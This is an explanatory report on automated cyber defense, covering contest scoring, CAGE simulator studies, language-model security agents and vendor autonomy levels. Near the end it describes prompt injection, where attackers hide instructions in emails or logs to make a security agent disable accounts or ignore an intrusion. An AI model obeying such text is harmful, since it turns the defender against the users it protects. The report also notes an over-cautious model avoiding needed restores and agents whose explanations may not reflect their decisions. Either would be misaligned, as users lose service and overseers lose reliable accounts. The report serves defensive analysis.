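The formula penalized preventive repairs. For a team that only defends, the evaluation factor is always 1, and a program earns 2 points a round if nobody breaks into it and 1 if somebody does. Installing a repair in advance loses the team 2 points, and each round of successful attacks it prevents saves 1, so the repair gains points only if it prevents more than two such rounds. If a rival is already breaking into the program every round, the repair loses only 1 point, which the team recovers in the next round.

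A repair that slowed the program lowered its score in every later round. Brumley (2018), whose company built the winning system, wrote in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a repair with more than 5% overhead could be worse than running the original, flawed program.

Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 sets of programs. Price and colleagues concluded that repairing a program only after an attack would have scored higher. But that strategy requires a system to recognize a successful attack, which the third-place team, Shellphish, considered very difficult.

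Shellphish, a group from the University of California, Santa Barbara, had expected rivals to break into about 70% of the programs, so its system repaired nearly all of them. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% of its repairs had broken a program or slowed it too much. In the final, the system had to withdraw 17 of 78 repairs for these reasons. Phrack's *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (2017), the team's own account, estimates that downtime after repairs cost about 17,000 points. The team then recalculated its score under other strategies:

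| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Repair every program if possible (the actual strategy) | 254,452 | Third |
| Do nothing at all | 255,678 | Third |
| Attack but never repair | 267,065 | Second |
| Attack first, then repair | 271,506 | First |

Using DARPA's data, *the only winning move* (fuzyll, 2016) separately calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points, also enough for third place. Both figures may be too high, because they count only attacks that worked against at least one real competitor. Some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have succeeded against an unrepaired one.

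*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) takes this result as a warning that reducing security to one number can reward bad defenses. Fuzyll thought the contest was well designed and blamed the systems' immaturity. Both explanations are plausible, but the contest also lasted only nine hours. A company may run the same flawed program for years, which gives a repair much more time to make up for its downtime.

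Automatic reversal also went wrong. In round 39, Shellphish's system repaired one program, and the measured performance of all its other repaired programs then dropped sharply. The system then withdrew every repair, which caused more downtime and left the programs exposed. Its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next. An attacker might be able to provoke such a reversal. Price and colleagues describe a team whose attacks left a rival's machine running an endless loop, which could slow the other programs on it.

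In DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, systems also had to find and repair flaws, but did not attack one another. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on one of the systems, incorrect repairs significantly lowered a team's score.

### The CAGE challenges

In the CAGE challenges, an automated defender has to contain an intruder who is already inside the network, so its decisions are closer to those that Darktrace and Defender make. The Technical Cooperation Program, a defense research partnership of five English-speaking countries, releases the challenges with a free simulator called CybORG.

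*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2, which ran in 2022. The defender protects a factory's network, which has three parts: user machines, the servers that support them, and an operational section with a server the factory can't work without. The attacker starts with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server and disrupt it.

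The organizers wrote the attackers as fixed scripts. "B-line" starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest route, while "Meander" explores one section at a time. A third script does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognize a network that is not under attack. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) explains that the simulator can also imitate ordinary users, whose activity sets off false alarms.

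At each step, the defender chooses one of 145 actions. It can look for signs of intrusion across the network or on one machine, or set up a decoy service to delay the attacker. "Remove" deletes the attacker's programs from a machine but fails if the attacker has full control. "Restore" always returns the machine to a clean state.

The defender starts with 0 points and can only lose them:

| Event | Points lost |
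|---|---|
| The attacker has full control of an ordinary machine (except the one where it started) | 0.1 per step |
| The attacker has full control of a server | 1 per step |
| The defender restores a machine | 1 |
| The attacker disrupts the operational server | 10 each time |

### Restoring too early or too late

Suppose the defender receives a doubtful alert about one of the supporting servers. It can restore the server immediately, in step 5, or wait until step 12 to be sure. The table leaves out any user machines the attacker takes over on the way.

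| Decision and outcome | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Restore in step 5, whether or not the alert was real | 1 |
| Wait, and the alert was false | 0 |
| Wait, and the attacker controls the server in steps 5 to 11 | 7 + 1 for the Restore = 8 |
| Wait, and the attacker also controls the operational server in steps 10 to 12 and disrupts it twice | 7 + 3 + 20 + 2 for two Restores = 32 |

Restoring a healthy server early therefore loses an eighth as many points as restoring a compromised one late, even if the attacker gets no further. Under the break-even rule for automatic action, early restoration is better when the probability of a real attack exceeds 1/8, or 12.5%. If the attacker would go on to disrupt the operational server, the threshold falls to 1/32, or about 3%. For an ordinary user machine, waiting loses 0.7 + 1 = 1.7 points if the alert is real, so the threshold rises to 59%.

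A defender that learns from these penalties has an incentive to restore many healthy servers. The penalty for a Restore is the same for a spare computer as for the operational server, and the formula has no term for the work users lose while a machine is down.

### The winning defenders and their scores

Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in the simulator and gradually favors those that lead to better scores. The organizers evaluated 16 of the 18 entries over 1,000 episodes for each combination of attacker and episode length.

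The best approach overall was hierarchical. Typically in this design, a selector identifies the attacker and hands control to a policy (a learned way of choosing actions) trained against it. The top entry lost about 3.5 points on average in 30 steps against B-line and about 17 in 100 steps against Meander. An entry that combined several policies did better against B-line over 100 steps, losing about 11 points compared with 14 for the top entry. The selector suits a contest with two known attackers, but a real intruder might not resemble either of them.

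CAGE 4, released in 2024, treats ordinary users more realistically. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which includes a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor's network where the attacker starts. Five defenders each protect part of the overall network. Simulated users do their own work, use shared services and occasionally fall for phishing, which can give the attacker another machine. The defenders lose points when users can't work, whether the attacker or the defense is responsible.

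One of the best entries was KEEP, a reinforcement-learning defender that represents the network as a graph of connected machines, files and ports. It scored −193.68 on the official leaderboard. H-MARL Expert, a hierarchical defender, has a self-reported score of −129.53.

These scores are imprecise. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both defenders and closely reproduced their scores. But the official evaluation does not fix a defender's random choices, so the same defender can score differently each time. The researchers' 95% interval for KEEP was more than 20 points wide, while less than 5 points separated first and second place on the leaderboard.

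They also found that the simulator deducts 1 point for every Restore, although the challenge's published reward tables don't list this penalty. It made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses, or nearly 80 Restores in a 500-step episode. H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 51 points in their comparison, and 40 of those points came from using Restore less often.

By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its Restores were correct. Rice and colleagues caution that this share changes if one judges Restores by the network's true state rather than by the evidence the defender had.

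The simulator makes it hard to separate the harm that defenders cause from the harm that attackers cause. CAGE 4 has a function that is supposed to break down the penalties by machine, but it doesn't work.

The audit also tested outside intervention, using a supervisor program that knew which machines the attacker controlled and ordered the defenders to restore them. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes five steps, and the simulator discards any new order to a busy defender without reporting an error. Against an especially destructive attacker, only 60.5% of the supervisor's orders to the KEEP defenders and 35.8% of those to the H-MARL defenders took effect. When the supervisor waited until each defender was free, nearly all its orders took effect, and average scores improved by 173 points for KEEP and 316 for H-MARL. A human supervisor would face the same problem unless the system reported which orders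 it had carried out.

### Language models against reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning defender usually needs retraining when the network changes, and it can't readily explain its choices. A language model can give reasons and may apply general knowledge to a network it has never seen. Two studies comparing the methods reached opposite results.

In 2025, Castro and colleagues tested language models in CAGE 4, running two 500-step episodes per experiment. They compared a team of five defenders using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a team using their retrained version of KEEP. The KEEP team averaged −493 against several scripted attackers, while the language-model team averaged −2,547. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than having no defenders.

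The researchers did not try to maximize the language models' scores. They did not tell the models how the simulator awarded points, and warned them that restoring machines and blocking traffic could disrupt users. One model they examined closely, o3-mini, avoided Restore and preferred decoys and further analysis, perhaps because of this warning. Such caution can also harm users, since they lose service if the attacker stays in place. The model also sometimes misread which defender had sent a message.

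The language-model team took about 78 minutes per experiment, 104 times as long as the KEEP team. That works out to one or two seconds per decision, a delay that would matter little against an intruder who takes half an hour to reach a second machine.

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, got a very different result in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They divided the defender into a planner, which chooses part of the network every five steps, and an executor, which acts there in every step. The executor can deploy a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. They tested six language models, without further training, on networks of three sizes, and ran 20 episodes of 100 steps for each combination of model and network size.

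For some defenders, the table gives the percentage of steps in which the attacker gained a new machine, followed by the percentage in which it disrupted its target.

| Planner and executor | 15 machines | 100 machines | 1,010 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for both, retrained for each size | 5.32 / 1.22 | 14.88 / 5.10 | 17.95 / 15.20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B as planner only | 7.15 / 16.45 | 11.95 / 3.20 | 11.75 / 9.25 |
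| Llama-3.3-70B for both | 1.15 / 0.10 | 1.40 / 0.05 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Trendyol-70B, a cybersecurity model, for both | 1.30 / 0.05 | 8.70 / 2.80 | 14.45 / 11.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B for both | 10.60 / 4.45 | 17.85 / 5.75 | 17.00 / 14.10 |

Llama-3.3-70B almost completely stopped the attacker on all three networks, but only when it chose the individual actions as well as planning. On the largest network, three models produced identical results as planners for a trained executor, so their plans may have made little difference to what the executor did. Specialist training in security did not guarantee success.

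The study does not establish how much disruption this protection caused. The simulator deducts 10 points for isolating a healthy machine, but Doppalapudi and colleagues report neither the total scores nor the number of healthy machines isolated. On the network of 15 machines, a defender could stop the attacker from spreading by isolating every machine. On the network of 1,010 machines, 100 steps would be too few to do this, but a defender could still cut off an important group of servers.

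The penalties also do little to discourage long isolations. The defender loses 0.1 points per step for each isolated machine or decoy, up to a maximum of 1.5 points per step. Once 15 are in place, keeping more machines isolated does not increase this penalty.

The two studies can't show which method is better because they used different simulators, actions, attackers and models. KEEP may also be a stronger opponent than the standard reinforcement-learning policies in Cyberwheel, which performed poorly on large networks. Two episodes are very few, and Doppalapudi and colleagues used only one random seed. All the language models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

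### How far the results apply to real networks

The simulated actions are much simpler than real ones. In CybORG, Restore reliably removes the attacker. On a real server, an administrator may need hours to restore a backup, may lose recent data, and may find that the attacker had already compromised the backup. Cyberwheel's executor can isolate a machine but, unlike Darktrace, can't block just one kind of connection, which would be less disruptive.

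Unfamiliar attackers are a more serious problem. Castro and colleagues found that KEEP's score changed little from one scripted attacker to another. But when Rice and colleagues changed the script so that the attacker concentrated on disruption and returned to machines it already controlled, the losses of both KEEP and H-MARL Expert rose about sixfold. Part of that increase came from the attacker doing more damage with each machine rather than from the defenders' failure to adapt. Neither study used an attacker that learned from the defender's behavior, and Cyberwheel's attacker also followed a script.

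The evidence on unfamiliar networks is somewhat better. Llama-3.3-70B worked on all three sizes of network without retraining, although the researchers did not vary the layout separately. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning defender that protected parts of the CAGE 4 network that differed in size and layout, also without retraining. However, all the parts belonged to one simulated network and had the same kinds of machines and actions.

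The penalties are the hardest part to transfer because the designers did not derive them from measurements of a real network. In the CAGE 2 example, early restoration became worthwhile at a 12.5% probability of attack. If the designers had set the penalty for a Restore at 10 points instead of 1, waiting during a real attack would have lost the defender 17 points, and the threshold would have been 10/17, or 59%. A well-trained defender would then behave quite differently on the same network, against the same attacker and with the same evidence.

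A company that wanted to train its own defender would have to choose such numbers for every machine, and they would change during the day. Restarting a payroll server may be harmless on most nights but very disruptive on the night before payday. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used a language model to propose the rewards, and its simulations suggest that the resulting defenders delayed the attacker's disruption for longer. This saves the designers some work, but somebody still has to specify what an hour without a particular server costs the company.

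Rice and colleagues know of no working network that uses a response policy trained by reinforcement learning. Such a defender learns by making many mistakes, so a company can't let it practice against real intrusions on the systems its staff are using.

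## Language-model agents in security operations

Reinforcement-learning defenders have so far been used only in simulators, but companies already sell language-model agents to security operations centers (SOCs). These agents work through a task in steps, using software tools and reading their results. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Microsoft had released more than a dozen for its assistant Security Copilot by September 2025, including one that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees.

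Much of the demand for these agents comes from overworked security teams. According to Microsoft, 42% of alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack the capacity, a figure from a 2026 report it produced with the research firm Omdia. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a remedy, but the figure is consistent with the base-rate calculation, in which even a good detector raises far more alarms than there are attacks.

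### From alert to recorded decision

Suppose that at 2:10 am someone logs in as an accountant from a country where she has never worked. A minute later, someone using her account creates a rule that moves every email containing the word "invoice" to a folder she never opens. Thieves who take over a mailbox to redirect payments often do this, so the detection system raises an alert and passes it to an agent.

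The language model relies on ordinary software to look things up. It receives an alert about a login as text, together with instructions and a list of available tools, and writes a request, for example for the account's logins over the past 30 days. The software runs the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then uses to write its next request. After several rounds, the text may show that the login came from an unknown device and that the company's travel system lists no trip.

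The model then writes an explanation, in this case that a thief probably has the accountant's password, and proposes an action, such as suspending the account. The surrounding software carries out the action, refers it to a person or blocks it. It also saves the queries, the results and the model's stated reasons so that an analyst can review them in the morning.

A playbook is a fixed set of automated steps that runs when a specified trigger occurs. One for this alert might suspend any account that logs in from a new country and creates an email rule within an hour, then notify the employee's manager. It takes the same steps every time, and an engineer can test every branch in advance. But it checks only what its author thought to include. If the accountant is tidying her mailbox at a conference abroad, the playbook suspends her account, while an agent may find her hotel booking and leave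 the account active. The agent may also miss the booking, or rely on a fake one that the thief has added to her calendar.

The two methods also work together. An agent can investigate an alert and then start a playbook, so the agent decides when to respond but the response itself is fixed. This gives the agent less autonomy than letting it write its own commands.

### Triage, recommendation and action

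Companies use "autonomous" for agents with very different powers. Some agents triage alerts, sorting them into those that need attention and those that don't. Others recommend a response, which a person then approves or carries out. Only a third kind changes something on the network by itself.

An agent that closes alerts without review can leave an attacker inside if it closes the wrong one, even though triage seems the safest task because it disconnects nobody. Whether this risk is acceptable depends on what would happen to the alerts otherwise. Suppose a team receives 1,000 alerts a week, 5 of them from real attacks, and has time to investigate 580. If it chose at random and never made a mistake, it would miss about 2 of the 5 attacks. An agent that read every alert and recognized 80% of the attacks would miss 1. The real gain is probably smaller, since teams skip the alerts that look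 least serious. The agent must also forward few enough alerts for the team to handle.

The line between recommending an action and taking it can also blur. If an analyst approves every suggestion within two seconds, the agent is in effect acting alone after a short delay.

### What four products may do alone

In July 2026, the US security company Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that suspends accounts without approval, which it describes in *The Clock Is Ticking*. Microsoft's *The agentic SOC* sets out a more gradual plan for its own agents. CrowdStrike's *Automate Response* explains how customers can connect an AI assistant to the company's Falcon platform. D3 Security's *Morpheus for Microsoft Sentinel* describes an agent system that works on top of Microsoft's monitoring product.

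| Product | What it may do without case-by-case approval | Where a person comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Blackpoint's AI SOC Agent | Suspend a Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace account, force a password reset and disrupt its active sessions | Cases outside the agent's confidence threshold |
| Microsoft's security agents | Triage and investigate; contain accounts and devices at the last stage of Microsoft's plan | Supervising the agents, and judging ambiguous cases |
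| CrowdStrike's Falcon with an AI assistant | Contain a machine after a critical detection, through a preset workflow | An analyst directs the assistant to contain a machine or block an indicator of compromise, such as a malicious file or address |
| D3's Morpheus | Investigate every alert; take whatever actions the customer's policy allows | Approvals that the customer sets for each action |

Blackpoint's agent has the clearest power to act. The company says it contains an attack in under two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best. A machine-learning filter first separates likely threats from noise, and the agent acts only on certain patterns, such as suspicious logins and email rules. Blackpoint does not explain how much of the decision comes from a language model. The trigger it describes could be an ordinary classifier, with the language model mainly writing up the reasons.

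Blackpoint's system can take only a few actions, but the effect of a single action varies widely. Blackpoint sells to managed service providers, which run computer systems for many smaller companies. Suspending a provider's administrator account could protect hundreds of clients if the account has been stolen, but could leave them all without support if the suspension is a mistake. An analyst is available by phone, but Blackpoint does not specify who may restore a suspended account or how long that takes.

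Microsoft uses fixed controls in Defender to block known attack patterns within seconds, and agents to investigate what else the attacker may have done. The fastest actions therefore don't have to wait for a language model. Microsoft calls the fixed controls "deterministic", which describes their responses better than Defender's verdicts, since the verdicts come partly from machine learning. Agents would contain accounts and isolate devices themselves only in the third stage of a company's adoption, after they have built a track record on narrower tasks.

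Each Microsoft agent has its own identity in Entra, so administrators can restrict its access much as they would an employee's. Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Expands Sentinel with New AI Agent Capabilities* (2025) noted that Microsoft had not said whether every agent action needs human approval. In November 2025 Microsoft began extending Security Copilot to all customers on its Microsoft 365 E5 plan, giving them 30 days' notice before activation. As with attack disruption, many companies will get it with a subscription they already have.

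CrowdStrike's arrangement gives the customer the most freedom and the most responsibility. Customers can connect a general-purpose assistant such as Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to tools. The Falcon platform can run scripts and change settings on thousands of computers, and CrowdStrike promotes AI as one way to trigger its response functions. An agent with all these permissions could run almost arbitrary commands. An agent with the same language model could do much less if it were only allowed to isolate and reconnect computers.

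### Keeping permission outside the model

Microsoft's *Autonomous AI Cyberattacks*, published on November 23, 2026, proposes limiting what an agent can do by separating reading, reasoning, deciding and acting, and applying separate controls to each. The Microsoft employee who wrote it stresses that his design is neither a Microsoft product nor an official framework.

In the accountant's case, the agent would have read-only access. It would read the login records, reason about them, and recommend suspending the account. Ordinary software would then apply a fixed policy, checking whether suspension is on a list of allowed actions and how risky it is for this account. It might approve suspending an accountant's account but send the same request for an administrator's account to a person. If the suspension is approved, a separate component with permission to suspend accounts would carry it out.

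Separating the policy check from the agent matters because nobody can be sure what a language model will propose. A program that compares an account with a list of administrators gives the same answer every time, and the wording of an email can't change it. But the check can still fail if it relies on the agent for its facts, since the agent might describe an administrator as an ordinary user. The policy should get the account's role directly from the company's directory.

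Incomplete data is another weakness. The proposal warns that if login records are missing or nobody has recorded who owns a machine, an agent may produce "a precise answer to the wrong question". It advises companies to start with simulated data and to measure unsafe actions as well as security benefits.

A company still has to choose which actions need approval. Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* offers five levels, adapted from those for self-driving cars. Applied to isolating a laptop, they work like this:

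| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0, manual | An analyst does everything |
| L1, advisory | The agent recommends isolation, and an analyst carries it out |
| L2, supervised | The agent isolates the laptop after a person approves |
| L3, conditional | The agent isolates up to, say, five workstations after high-confidence detections, and a person handles the exceptions |
| L4, independent | The agent isolates laptops by itself, and a person audits its actions later |

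Authority increases most between L2 and L3, where the agent first acts without a person approving each action. Zeltser sets the level separately for reading, changing, sending, spending and deleting. Isolating a computer counts as a change because the agent can reconnect it. Stopping a suspicious program counts as a deletion because it erases the program's memory, which may hold the only evidence of the attack. In Zeltser's sample table, an agent may read freely but needs approval to isolate a computer, which is stricter than Defender's default for workstations.

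Sorting actions one at a time can understate the danger of taking many at once. Disabling an account is reversible by this test, but when Defender disabled all 18 accounts on Enriquez's test network, nobody could use the domain. Zeltser partly addresses this by asking how much damage a wrong action could do and whether someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads. A numerical limit, such as the five workstations, is easier to enforce than either judgment.

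Blackpoint's confidence threshold is a different kind of limit. In KBKast's *Confidence Is Not Permission* (2026), Sean Duca, who heads the security company getsoteria.ai, argues that an agent should need both confidence and permission to act, and should not be able to set the boundary itself. In the break-even rule for automatic action, confidence corresponds to p, the probability of a real attack. Permission should depend largely on C, the harm from a mistake. A threshold that ignores C requires the same confidence to act on an intern's account as on a provider's administrator account.

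### What the published tests measure

Before Blackpoint let its agent act alone, it ran the agent alongside human analysts until their judgments consistently matched. This was a sensible precaution, similar to testing a Snort rule without letting it block traffic. But the company does not report how many cases it compared, how often the agent and analysts agreed, or how many suspensions have been wrong since then.

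A high rate of agreement between an agent and human analysts could be misleading. If 95% of alerts are harmless, an agent that calls every alert harmless will agree with a perfect analyst 95% of the time and miss every attack. A useful report would show separately how often the agent was right about attacks and about harmless activity.

Blackpoint's description of its training data is also inconsistent. The company's blog post mentions millions of accounts and thousands of breaches, while its press release from the same day, Blackpoint Cyber (2026), mentions nearly a million accounts and hundreds of breaches. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rate, but it is a reason to be careful with the company's other figures.

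Microsoft tested its agents on live work under the supervision of its own security staff and reports that they automated 75% of phishing and malware investigations. That figure doesn't measure how often the agents were right. The company also says that a vulnerability assessment that once took an engineer a full day now takes an agent less than an hour, but it doesn't compare the quality of the results.

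Microsoft gives a "99.99% confidence rating" for attack disruption in Defender, but elsewhere describes the system's standard as at least 99% precision. If Defender acted 30,000 times in a month, 99% precision would allow 300 wrong actions, while 99.99% would allow 3. Confidence also differs from precision, which is the share of actions that were correct, because a system can assign high confidence to a wrong action. Precision can only be measured by checking the results afterwards.

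*D3 Morpheus for Your Microsoft Security Environment* reports that D3 Security's Morpheus found the root cause in all three phishing scenarios of the company's own test against a competitor, Security Copilot. Three cases are far too few to establish accuracy, since an agent that finds the right cause only 70% of the time would still get all three right in about a third of such tests (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). D3 also says that Morpheus takes under two minutes to complete investigations that take an experienced analyst 30 to 60 minutes. This claim is probably more reliable, because speed is easier to measure than accuracy.

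All these companies were evaluating products they sell. A more convincing test would use a random sample of real alerts, including those the team had closed as harmless. Experts would judge each case without seeing the agent's answer, and the researchers would compare the agent with both human analysts and a playbook. They would also need many cases, because an agent that made 1,000 independent containment decisions without an error could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 0.3%.

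News reports are a poor substitute for such a test, because the number of public cases would be a poor guide to how often agents cut off legitimate users. A company whose agent has locked out its own staff has little reason to publish the incident, and the vendor has even less. The employees may not know that an agent was responsible, especially if the outage lasts only a few minutes.

### Errors that vary between runs

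Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can investigate the same alert twice and reach different conclusions, for example because it checked the travel system on only one of the runs. A playbook given the same input and settings will repeat any mistake it makes.

Errors that vary between runs can affect fewer computers than consistent errors, but they are harder to find and fix. A bad rule that matches a harmless program on 10,000 computers can quarantine it on all of them, as McAfee's signature did with part of Windows. An agent that wrongly judges the program malicious in 1% of investigations would affect about 100. However, if an agent wrongly suspends an account in 2% of its runs on a particular alert, ten test runs would have an 82% chance of showing no error. An engineer would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once.

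Running the agent three times and taking the majority answer can reduce random errors, though it triples the cost. If each run has a 10% chance of error and the runs err independently, the majority is wrong about 2.8% of the time. But the runs use the same model and much of the same evidence, so their errors may coincide. If the model mistakes an unfamiliar backup tool for ransomware, for example, all three runs may agree on the wrong answer.

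### Hostile text in the evidence

An agent investigates attacks by reading material that attackers can write, such as emails, file names and parts of log entries. A language model also receives its instructions as text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the evidence. This attack is known as prompt injection. Microsoft's November proposal treats all such material, and even messages from other agents, as possibly hostile.

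An attacker might try to make the agent disable a legitimate account. This resembles forging a supplier's address so that an intrusion prevention system blocks the supplier, but here the attacker can target any action the agent is allowed to take. A fixed policy outside the model limits the damage, because the agent can't disable an account that the policy protects.

The same policy gives much less protection if the attacker wants the agent to do nothing. An agent misled into calling an intrusion harmless will not request any action, so there is no request for the policy to block. Companies can respond by having a person review a random sample of closed alerts, or by letting conventional detectors block the clearest attacks whatever the agent concludes. Microsoft's division between fixed controls and investigating agents provides the second safeguard.

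Zeltser advises that if an agent reads untrusted material, a person should approve every action whose mistakes would be seriously harmful or hard to reverse. Security agents read such material almost all the time, so applying this rule strictly would prohibit much of the unsupervised containment that vendors now offer. Zeltser also allows a company to let the agent keep more autonomy and tighten its limits instead, for example by restricting which systems it can change. The agent's read access also needs limits, because hidden instructions could lead it to search mailboxes unrelated to the case.

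### What an explanation is worth

Written reasons can make an agent easier to check than a classifier that produces only a score. If the agent writes that it suspended an employee's account because the login came from an unknown device, an analyst can look up the device. If the record shows that the agent never queried the travel system, the analyst can check there whether the employee was traveling.

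An agent's explanation of its verdict is also text generated by the model, and it may not reflect what led to the decision. It can cite evidence that the agent misread or omit evidence that pointed the other way. A fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may persuade a tired analyst more than a bare score would. The agent's queries and their results are better evidence than its explanation because ordinary software records them. An interface could show these first and ask the analyst for a verdict before revealing the agent's.

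Explanations also have to serve people outside the security team. ISACA's *Autonomous Red vs Blue Teaming* points out that opaque models may not provide reasons that satisfy an audit or that a nontechnical regulator can interpret. If an agent suspended a doctor's account during surgery, the hospital would need to establish who had authorized the agent to do so. It could find this in a record of the agent's permissions, but not in the model's explanation of its own reasoning.

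### The argument over removing approval

In *Autonomous AI Defense* (2026), Curt Aubley argues for removing most approval steps. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which sells autonomous defense and remediation. He says attackers now move at machine speed, so defenders can't wait for a person at every step. He complains that teams spend months writing playbooks that are probably obsolete by the time they work. He thinks agents should investigate and repair problems by themselves, while people oversee the policies and protect critical systems.

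His proposal is more cautious than his call to take AI "off the leash". Customers would allow automatic repairs on low-risk machines but review and approve any action to isolate, restart or patch high-value systems. The policy would vary by type of asset, much as in Zeltser's table.

Aubley's strongest point is that requiring approval slows the response to a fast-moving attack. His statistic that attackers have a 241-day head start on average is instead an argument for earlier detection. Removing an approval step saves minutes or hours after an attack is detected, but it doesn't shorten the months before that. Better investigation of neglected alerts might, and an agent can do that without permission to disconnect anything. Aubley concedes that outcomes won't always be perfect but gives no error rate.

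In *Assume Autonomy*, written in October, Rik Ferguson (2026) also expects both attackers and defenders to use autonomous systems, but he concentrates on the risks of the defenders' systems. He wants security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before automated decisions outpace human control. Ferguson is vice president of security intelligence at Forescout, which sells software for identifying and controlling devices on a network.

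Forescout's *Frontier Models Prompt Need for New AI Security Framework* lists his four conditions for autonomous defense:

- Context: the system understands what a machine does, what depends on it and what an action would disrupt.
- Constraint: the system acts only within limits set for each type of asset and level of risk.
- Reversibility: somebody can undo an action as fast as the system took it.
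- Transparency: people can see why the system acted.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. After the decision to isolate QNET's computer, Defender took 26 seconds to do it, but an employee locked out of her account at night may wait hours for an administrator to restore access. Most published products would have difficulty meeting a strict version of this condition, because they automate the action but rely on people to reverse it.

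Forescout's first practical recommendation is to know every device on the network, which its products help customers do. This knowledge is useful because an agent with no record that a server runs a hospital's pharmacy can't assess the effect of isolating it. But Forescout's commercial interest explains why it puts visibility ahead of, for example, independent tests of the agents. Ferguson also told EM360Tech in June 2026 that AI had been "engineered for speed, not accuracy", which is a reason to be wary of judging an agent by its response time.

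Aubley and Ferguson therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept automatic action and want its limits to depend on the asset. Aubley considers unnecessary approval steps the main danger, while Ferguson gives more weight to the consequences of an automated defender's mistakes.

By the break-even rule, whether an agent should ask an analyst before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the agent is right in 90% of its containment proposals and the analyst is always right. Acting at once is then better than asking if the delay would allow more than a certain share of the damage that containment would prevent. With the earlier figures, that share is about 0.6% for the laptop and about 56% for the central login server.

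If the analyst approves everything, asking for approval is always worse than acting at once, because it delays the response without preventing mistakes. Computer Weekly's *Assume autonomy*, an opinion piece that sets out the same four conditions, calls approval by a disengaged analyst an "operational liability". For example, a Cloudflare operator copied an impossible packet length into a rule in 2013. Approval is worth keeping where reviewers have the time and information to reject a recommendation, and a company can test this by occasionally inserting a wrong one and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

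Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who has no product to sell, raises a more fundamental objection. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), he discusses a security researcher's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. An attacker's agent can tell whether an exploit worked and try again if it failed. Chismon argues, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that defense often has no such clear sign of success, and that a failed defensive action can break the system it was meant to protect. Someone therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

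Faster attacks don't automatically justify giving defensive agents as much freedom as attacking ones, because an attacker can let an agent fail 99 times for one success, while a company may not survive many failures on its own network. But Chismon's requirement that a person weigh each action is hard to reconcile with attacks that finish in minutes. A company could instead have a person weigh a class of actions in advance and answer for the results, which is how Snort rules and Cloudflare's filters already work. This is harder with an agent than with a packet filter, because the person can foresee much less of what the agent will encounter.

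The NCSC is itself developing Cyber Shield, a national system that will use agents to find weaknesses and defend against attacks in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the system's requirements. Chismon does not reject autonomous defense altogether, but he thinks no one has yet solved the problem of making such agents safe enough to deploy. He suggests that organizations begin with low-risk work, such as summarizing threat reports for analysts.

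## Industrial control networks and official guidance on automatic containment

In a factory, power station or waterworks, a mistaken defensive action can cause physical damage because the control network carries commands to pumps, valves and furnaces. These networks are part of operational technology (OT), the engineering term for programmable systems that monitor or change the physical world. Official guidance for OT relies mainly on monitoring and alarms, and people still make most decisions to disconnect something.

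### Why a dropped command matters more in a plant

A controller is a small computer that reads sensors and runs a machine. Operators in a control room supervise many controllers through screens that show readings such as pressure or tank level. The controllers and screens exchange short messages, often on a fixed schedule.

If an inline intrusion prevention system drops a command to stop a pump, the pump keeps running, whereas a user whose web request is dropped can reload the page. If the system drops readings sent to the control room, the operators lose their view of the process, and a screen that still shows the last reading may mislead them more than a blank one. Some controllers also stop their machine after missing several messages, so the block itself can halt production.

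Hostile commands are also hard to recognize. An attacker who has taken over a control-room computer can send the same "open valve" message that an operator sends every day, so a signature cannot distinguish the two. Unusual behavior is an unreliable sign of an attack because repairs, restarts and emergencies also cause it.

Security teams therefore often monitor control networks passively. A network tap, or a spare port on a switch, copies the traffic to a sensor that can't block it, and the plant keeps running if the sensor crashes. But Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023) warn in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* that copying traffic can slow an OT system, especially when a switch does the copying.

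### What the NIST guide says about intrusion prevention

The guide, by Stouffer and colleagues, is Revision 3 of NIST's Special Publication 800-82, the main US reference on the subject. It replaced a 2015 edition. In July 2024 NIST noted some potential updates to it, but these were not official changes.

The guide's advice on network monitoring lists intrusion prevention systems among the tools that can generate alarms about suspicious traffic, but it neither recommends nor forbids automatic blocking. It requires OT security staff to help interpret the alerts, since a brief disturbance in the process can resemble an attack. The guide adds that automation may be impossible in some plants because the equipment is too sensitive or lacks the computing resources. Its example is software that actively scans devices, so the passage is only indirect evidence about blocking.

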